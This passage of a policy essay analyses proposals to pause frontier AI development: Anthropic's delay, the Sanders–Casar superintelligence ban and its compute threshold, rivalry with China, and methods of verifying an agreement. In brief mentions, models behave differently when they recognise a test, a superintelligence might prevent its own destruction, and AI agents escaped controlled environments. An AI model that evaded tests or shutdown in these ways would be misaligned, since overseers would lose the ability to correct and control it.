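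Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to the new model in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. Outsiders cannot confirm the delay because none of them saw the original schedule. But a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, which is why even the Tech Trenches blogger believes that the schedule changed in some way. The prospectus also makes Amodei's November announcement less impressive, because by then investors had been able to read about the decision for five weeks.

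Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, not the release of a model as several news reports said, and its existing products stayed on sale. The Business Times quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, since the delay may set Anthropic back considerably against OpenAI while giving everyone else almost no extra time.

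Amodei's law could hurt smaller rivals. He would exempt companies well behind the frontier, but a company trying to catch up would eventually face the same testing and evaluators with far less money to pay for them than Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion. However, the 90-day waiting period would apply first to whoever had the best model, giving competitors time to close the gap, so it seems a poor way for a leading company to protect its position. Other companies have not rushed to adopt the plan, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that it met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

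A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model under the draft, and it would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a much broader power to block models and for states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

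Anthropic may have changed its mind in between, and one of its policy staff promised to revise the section on state rules soon after the leak. Advocates often ask for less than they want, as the people who defended moderate requests in 2023 pointed out, but they usually make the smaller request in public too. A company that asks for strict rules in an essay and mild ones in a private meeting gets credit for the strict rules and may get the mild ones. Congressional staff could settle the matter by asking Anthropic for bill text that matches the essay, which named no bill, sponsor or committee for its speed limit.

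## Turning the request into a law

A request can change when lawmakers turn it into a bill. In March 2026, Senate lawyers drafted a bill for Bernie Sanders. Its opening findings quote the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause on training and its later call for a prohibition on superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). But the next section would place a moratorium on building new AI data centres.

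A construction ban is fairly easy to write and enforce, because an inspector can see a building site. But companies could have kept training larger models in the data centres they already had, so at first the ban would have done little about the training runs that worried the signatories.

Six months later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote a bill much closer to what the researchers had requested. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic five days later, so his announcement can't have prompted the bill. The Standard reports that Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

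### What the bill would do

The bill combines a superintelligence ban with a pause, and adds a licensing system for afterwards:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence.
- **A ban on warning signs.** Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence.
- **A pause.** Work on advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had written safety rules.
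- **Licences.** After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

A legislator could easily want one of these without the others. For example, one who wants to ban superintelligence may not want a new cabinet department.

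### Defining superintelligence

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, describes AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

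Under the first version, a model that merely equalled people at a wide range of office work might have counted as superintelligence. The second version sets a higher bar, which makes sense if the sponsors wanted to avoid banning ordinary chatbots by accident. However, the sponsors' description still doesn't specify which humans the AI has to exceed. Suppose a regulator tests a model in 100 fields, and it beats the average adult in 80 of them but the best specialist in only 15. It exceeds human ability in most domains by the first comparison and falls far short by the second. (These figures are invented.)

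The choice of fields also affects the result. A list that divides mathematics into twenty subjects and counts nursing as one will make an AI model look much closer to superintelligence than a list that does the opposite. A company and a regulator could each produce a reasonable list and reach different answers.

The definition is even harder to apply before training. Developers can use small training runs to predict a larger model's perplexity, the score that Altman and Brockman want to use for their capability thresholds. But a regulator can't tell from a perplexity score whether the finished model will be better than people at legal work or at breaking into computers. The regulator would have to wait for test results, and by then the company would already have developed the system that the law forbids.

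The second half of the definition is no easier to test. Evaluators can't safely test directly whether an AI could overthrow the government, so they would have to examine narrower skills, such as hacking and deception, and estimate what a model could achieve by combining them. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody builds, but if the researchers who fear loss of control are right, a superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

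### The drafters' answer

The ban on precursor traits is the drafters' best answer to these problems. The law would apply to abilities that should appear before superintelligence and that evaluators already try to measure, so a regulator would not have to recognise superintelligence itself. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

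Governments control nuclear weapons in a similar way, by restricting enriched uranium as well as finished bombs. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but measurements of a model's abilities depend on the tester's skill, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the most detailed case against this part of the bill. The bill makes a system illegal if it has any one of six precursor traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Yet when the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that models can get around restrictions and hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

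By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would make the leading models illegal as soon as it took effect. They may have intended this, since Casar promised that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI. But many people will assume that a ban on superintelligence concerns a future machine, and a legislator who votes for it should know that it could cover products people use at work.

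Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is compatible with Reason's argument, because a simple chatbot might have none of the six traits, while the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude have at least one. The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. Removing the first trait would be difficult, because being good at AI research mostly means being good at programming and analysing data, skills that customers pay for.

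Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws against possessing explosives work the same way, and a law that waited for a superintelligence to do harm would probably be useless. The stronger complaint is that people can identify explosives much more reliably than a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. A broad reading of that phrase might include any model that is good at writing software.

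Supporters inside the companies are more worried about a ban that is too weak. The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." For someone who holds Scholz's view, a definition that mistakenly bans some useful models is far less harmful than one that misses a dangerous model. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will consider the overly broad definition worse, and better drafting won't resolve that disagreement.

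The day before Sanders introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This probably wouldn't affect a prosecution, because a court would follow the definition in the statute. But it could confuse voters if Congress banned "artificial superintelligence" while federal agencies used "super intelligence" for their ordinary AI software.

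### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The drafters based the pause on a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The House bill would generally cover any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, the two main kinds of computer arithmetic, so a company couldn't avoid the law by switching between them.

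The great advantage of this measure is that a regulator can estimate it before training starts. For a typical language model, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

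So Llama 3.1 is nearly four times over the line.

A regulator can check such a figure against the company's hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach the threshold, and 200,000 would take about a day and a half. The largest companies could reach the threshold over a weekend, so inspectors would need to know about a training run in advance.

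Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The bill's threshold is about half that. The Future of Life Institute's letter set its limit at GPT-4 in March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. Sanders and Casar therefore proposed a stricter limit three and a half years later, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between.

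By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers, and the number must be much higher now. So "advanced AI" in the bill is a much larger category than frontier AI. It includes models that their developers have since replaced and models from companies far behind the leading ones.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies couldn't deploy any they had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is extra training for a finished model.) Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so a university researcher who adapted it to read medical notes might break the law. The rule would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the law included an exception for repairs like the one in Alaga and Schuett's design.

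The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for a much milder purpose. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to assess that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. Supporters of the American bill can fairly point out that companies are already used to counting operations for regulators. But the threshold matters less in Europe, where a harmless model that exceeds it creates extra paperwork, than under the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop all work on that model.

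### What efficient training does to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A 2024 paper by researchers at Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, a model that just reached the threshold when the law passed would soon take much less computation to reproduce.

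| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 days |
| 3 | 0.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 days |

On the same trend, a developer could have matched GPT-4 without crossing the threshold by about November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release. By December 2026, matching it would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. The trend comes from data up to 2023 and may not have held exactly, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did train a strong model below the threshold in 2024. Its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, by the same formula when counting only the parameters in use for each token. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many of DeepSeek's own tests.

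The bill's drafters expected some of this and had the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. If Epoch AI's trend held, the secretary would need to cut the threshold by nearly two-thirds each year to keep covering the same level of ability. That would correct the average drift, but after three years 500 chips could reach the threshold in under a month. The law would then cover many start-ups and universities, and inspectors would have far more places to watch.

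The secretary could instead raise the threshold to cover only the newest models. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would legalize building models as capable as those Congress had considered dangerous enough to pause. A secretary who opposed the pause could also raise the threshold until it covered almost nothing, unless the law limits how far it can be raised.

No adjustment would make training computation a complete measure of ability. A company can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which transfers much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation. It can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it work longer on each question or giving it better tools. The ban on precursor traits could catch a dangerous model below the computation threshold, but only after somebody had tested it.

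These weaknesses are a good reason to use the threshold to decide which models officials should examine first, but not a reason for Congress to do without one. If a pause relied only on what models can do, companies wouldn't know whether they could start a training run, and a regulator couldn't stop them until it had the results.

### When the pause would end

The pause has no fixed length and would last until the department had a full staff and the required safety rules were in place. Congress has often taken years to get a disputed agency running. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A new AI department would also have to recruit experts from companies that pay much more than the government does.

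This condition has little to do with safety. The pause could drag on because senators refused to confirm a secretary, even if researchers had solved the problems that worried Congress. Or a president who wanted to end it quickly could fill the jobs with people who would write weak rules. The day before the bill was introduced in the Senate, Trump promised, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

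The sponsors can reply that licensing would begin when the pause ends, and that officials would still examine each advanced model before approving it. That is reasonable if the officials have a good test, but Congress would be leaving the hardest decision, how safe is safe enough, to a department that does not exist yet. Bourgon's proposal to the Senate in 2023 had a similar gap.

The pause might also begin months before there is a secretary to adjust the compute threshold.

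### Prison for recklessness

The strictest penalties are for individuals. Company decision-makers and people acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain parts of the law. The sponsors compare these prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

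Alaga and Schuett noticed that a rich company might pay a financial penalty and carry on. Prison deals with this problem because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

In most American criminal law, a person is reckless if they know about a substantial risk and take it anyway. The drafters had a good reason not to require intent, since almost nobody intends to lose control of an AI system, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that an executive meant to create a forbidden trait. But frontier developers often don't know which abilities a model will have until they train it, and they are aware of this. A strict prosecutor could call training the model anyway reckless, which would make ordinary frontier research a crime. Courts can also strike down a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" seems likely to be challenged as too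 vague.

The penalties might also discourage testing, because an engineer who discovers that a model can automate AI research creates evidence that the company knew about the danger, and one who never tests for this can plead ignorance. Bourgon found a similar flaw in President Biden's reporting rules. The bill would have the new department monitor frontier systems throughout their development, which should help, but only once the department has the staff to do it.

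### Narrower bills

Sanders and Casar's bill was competing with many others. By mid-September, lawmakers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders that month to speed up work on pending AI oversight bills. The members cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments, which suggests they shared some of the sponsors' alarm.

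Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is probably an easier vote for such members. The Department of Homeland Security would issue the shutdown orders, and only after a serious incident, so Congress would not have to define superintelligence or create a department. Officials would need to show that something had gone wrong, and the Hugging Face break-in is a clear example of what that might look like. The bill also has a sponsor from each party.

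However, a shutdown order works only if officials hear about the incident in time and the company can still control the system. The researchers who want a pause are most afraid that the company will lose control. The bill would be more useful against accidents like the break-in than against the loss of control that Bourgon or Kokotajlo described to senators.

Under the shutdown bill, each order would follow an incident involving a particular system, so officials could not pause the whole industry. A later Congress could still add that power, and by then the government would have some practice in ordering companies to stop. The political risk is that legislators might feel they had dealt with the problem. Some AI safety researchers feared this when they warned against asking for the wrong rules. Amodei's proposal to let officials block a model before its release falls between the two bills.

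White House policy is another reason to prefer a narrower bill. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before companies release new models, so licensing would put the Sanders and Casar bill in direct conflict with it. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee and the House version to the Oversight Committee, and neither has become law. Both versions and the Kill Switch Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

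By November, Casar was promoting a narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" might even win Republican support. He wanted the ban to last until people had better control of the situation, so it would pause one kind of research and presumably let companies continue the rest.

When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. But Reason found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without a definition, so the skinny bill would need new wording.

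If Congress banned AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human input, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step. A ban on any system that "greatly accelerates" AI research might cover the tools that Anthropic's programmers use every day.

Congress could set a numerical limit, for example by banning any system that makes research more than twice as fast. The closest existing measurement is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range includes values above and below the limit, neither a prosecutor nor Anthropic could use it to prove whether Anthropic had exceeded the limit.

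## Rivalry with China and the search for an international agreement

Congress can stop American companies from training AI models, but not Chinese ones. On 13 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. President Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

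Johnson and Trump were attacking regulation in general, and neither man set out the case against a pause in detail. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. A pause passed by Congress would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue.
2. The American lead is short, so Chinese companies would take it over before the pause ended.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of carrying on. Chinese developers would find superintelligence just as hard to control, and if they did manage it, the Chinese Communist Party would direct the most powerful technology in the world.
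4. The United States should therefore not pause.

This version of the argument is harder to answer than Johnson's because it can persuade someone who thinks AI might kill everyone. If superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it, an American pause could move the danger to China without reducing it.

### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing chips, not models, when he said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was also defending his government's export policy.

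If the United States is seven months ahead and Chinese companies keep going at the same speed, a 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would leave it about four months ahead, and a six-month pause would leave it one month ahead. After a two-year pause, it would be 17 months behind. Sanders and Casar's pause would last until a new federal department was running, which could easily take two years.

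Chinese companies might not keep up the same pace, though, because some of their progress depends on American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. A company that learns by imitation has less to copy once it catches up, so it would probably slow down as it reached the point where the Americans had stopped. It could still overtake them, since Chinese researchers have many ideas of their own.

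Recursive self-improvement makes even a short delay look riskier. If AI systems take over most AI research, a company with a three-month lead at that point could greatly extend it. People who expect this within a year or two have a reason to oppose a pause of any length, but they also have the strongest reason to worry about losing control of AI.

### What chip controls can do

An American pause would not legally bind Chinese companies, but the United States has influence over their supply of chips. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Since October 2022, the United States has used this supply chain to limit what China can buy. It could keep doing so during a pause, which would leave Chinese companies short of hardware.

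Trump relaxed the limits in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip that is still the best Chinese buyers can get with a licence. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States must not lose the race. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but Bessent reported few orders, because China is trying to build its own chips.

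Chinese companies have also been able to rent computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on this in November 2026. According to Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, the US government then added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies to its export blacklist. The extent to which these rules slow China down will depend on enforcement, and a government can find a rented data centre more easily than a smuggled chip.

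Chip controls make a pause less risky for the United States but make an agreement with China harder to reach. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using the new rules to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*. The controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of pressure, and inspectors will struggle more to count the world's AI chips because more factories will make them.

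### What Chinese leaders have asked for

Johnson's argument assumes that China would refuse to slow down. Xi Jinping has not publicly offered to, but he does talk about losing control of AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

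But Xi has also promoted open-source AI, which would make a pause much harder to enforce because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that in a July speech in Shanghai he said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer ones develop their own. He also proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia and India.

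China's government has shown that it will restrict AI when it wants to. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots with regulators before launch. But these rules largely cover what chatbots say, so they are little evidence that Beijing would halt a training run for fear of losing control of the AI. China's armed forces also want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their enemies, says Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

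Some analysts think Beijing mainly wants to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor in Taiwan, said Xi's aim at his 2026 summits with Trump was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. He was discussing the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan. If the same is true of AI, American negotiators would need a deadline.

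### Who wins if nobody is in control

People who want a pause usually dispute the third premise. They argue that if no one can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first wins nothing. Mark Beall made this point to Congress in 2025.

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. But in November 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He wants AI researchers to leave what he calls the default path, which falls short of calling for a pause.

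The reply depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Trump told other leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. If he is right, the first country to build superintelligence will benefit enormously, and racing to build it is worthwhile. The disagreement is about whether people can control AI, so more facts about China won't settle it.

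Someone can accept the reply without wanting the United States to stop alone, because an uncontrolled superintelligence built in China would be just as deadly to Americans as one built in California. The same problem appeared in Grace's game. The reply is mainly an argument for getting both countries to stop.

Bessent makes the more modest argument that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. That is plausible for attacks from abroad, but the lead didn't stop American agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

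A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang argued that a country close to superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage its data centres, because they could not risk letting it succeed. If so, the calm American lead that the third premise compares with a Chinese one might never exist.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

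Johnson's argument is strongest against a unilateral pause, which would stop American companies regardless of what China did. Some advocates want such a pause. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and attached no condition about China. Sanders and Casar's bill would also take effect without waiting for other countries.

Congress could pass a law that pauses frontier AI development only once China accepts the same limits, so that the pause would not bind the United States alone. Such a law would place almost no burden on the United States before then, but the pause might never start, since each government could wait for the other to act first.

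Another option is for the United States to stop first and resume if China doesn't follow, which is close to what Lifland proposes. If the US lead is about seven months, it could try this for a few months without falling behind. The hard part would be setting a date to resume if China hasn't stopped. Companies would lobby for an early date, and the people who most fear AI would always want more time.

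Congress has passed a conditional pause before. In 1992, it halted American nuclear tests for nine months and barred them after September 1996 unless another country conducted one. That condition made sense because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away. A training run produces no such signal, so an AI pause would need another way to check whether the other side had stopped.

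### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how countries could check compliance with rules on AI development and use that involves thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely separate methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually combine these methods so that one could catch what another missed. But many of the devices either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined government.

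Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could start with sales records, since so few companies make the best chips. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Nvidia has built software that checks location in a similar way, but customers choose whether to install it, and it doesn't cover chips from other manufacturers.

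Next, inspectors would look for undeclared data centres. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could reach the Sanders and Casar threshold in 29 days. It would need roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, about as much electricity as 11,000 American homes use. Satellites and power records should reveal many sites of that size. A thousand chips would take about ten months to do the same work, but they would need only 1.4 megawatts, so a government could hide them in an ordinary industrial building.

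Monitoring what chips are used for is the hardest part. A pause on training would let companies keep running existing models for customers, and both kinds of work use the same chips. If every data centre had to shut down, inspectors could check by measuring heat and power, but hardly anyone proposes shutting down services such as ChatGPT.

One design would record the traffic between chips. Inspectors would pick some of the records at random, then have the company repeat that work on computers both sides trusted, to confirm that it matched what the company had declared. They would not need to check every chip. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for banned training. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the guilty ones (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if the 10,000 chips were missing from the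 inspectors' list, the chance would be zero. (The numbers are invented.)

| Task | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Sales records, few manufacturers, optional location software | A shared register that covers older, smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellite images, power records, experience from nuclear inspections | Inspectors with a right to enter, and rules on what they may see |
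| Monitoring training | Companies' own logs | Tamper-proof recorders and trusted computers for repeating the work |

Secrecy is a problem in every row of the table. A model is a file that a thief could copy, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on methods that would let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing the model.

An agreement also becomes harder to monitor as training becomes more efficient, because developers need fewer chips. A November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at MIRI would have countries register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a set that costs about half a million dollars. Many universities own that much computing power. A short pause could use a much higher limit, because efficiency would not improve much before it ended.

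These gaps are a good reason for governments to fund the research now, which is roughly what the company employees asked for in *Pacing the Frontier*, but a weaker reason to give up on an agreement. For months, a secret project would have to escape detection by satellites and foreign intelligence services and prevent leaks by its own staff. The other side only has to make cheating too risky to be worth trying.

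### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not propose a pause. Getting the United States and China to sign the same warning was still an achievement, and no later summit has clearly improved on it.

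The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to a pause. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was a voluntary version of a triggered pause, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no rival had to stop when one of them did.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, governments had become more interested in investment. The final statement did not call for a slowdown. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

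Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked for a slowdown at a side session in New Delhi in February 2026. He warned ministers from Singapore and Malaysia about a "cut-throat race" among the leading companies, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a summary that appears to be machine-written. He cited the more than 130,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement as evidence that political pressure could work. He also said that investors could no longer restrain the companies, because they could easily replace any investor's money.

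The officials had other priorities. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, saw a case for occasional pauses to test and audit systems, but he thought building shared incident reporting was most urgent. Singapore's Josephine Teo pointed out that small countries can't set the rules for AI that comes from elsewhere. She wanted more testing before rules are set, just as aviation authorities study how far apart aircraft must be before setting a distance. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have been on the panel, so the people listening to Tallinn could not have arranged the slowdown he wanted.

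### Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small private meetings, began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua University and is one of China's most respected computer scientists.

At the first meeting, they recommended red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. In Beijing the following March, they listed some, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This closely resembles the ban on recursive self-improvement that Casar was promoting two and a half years later, and it had Chinese supporters from the start. In Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to fund research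 on verification.

These statements describe something like a triggered pause, but they don't ask for a general halt. The scientists can't commit their governments to anything. Yao probably has more political access than most academics, since Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work, but the letter isn't evidence that Xi accepts his red lines. The meetings are most useful for producing wording that experts in both countries have already approved, which their governments could use if they ever want it.

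### The UN Security Council

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 and told it that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. Neither was campaigning for a general pause, and at most they wanted slower development.

The Security Council can impose obligations on every country, so in principle it could order a pause, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, as can Russia, Britain and France. Trump had promised the day before to encourage superintelligence, so a binding limit had almost no chance.

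### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi arranged new talks on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the new talks partly because Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

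The first session took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. They discussed AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Because this arrangement ties AI safety to tariffs and farm exports, a trade dispute could interrupt talks about loss of control. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

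Public accounts of the dialogue don't mention a pause. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That could be more useful than the incident channel, which, as Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin, is used only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. A shared test could eventually become the trigger for a joint pause, though neither government has suggested this.

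Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. The agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons but does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

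The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

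## Money, timetable and mistrust in Washington

Some members of Congress accept the warning about losing control of AI and have an answer to the argument about China, but still can't get a vote on a bill. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, faced this problem in September 2026 when he tried to stop the House of Representatives from going home.

### Four days in September

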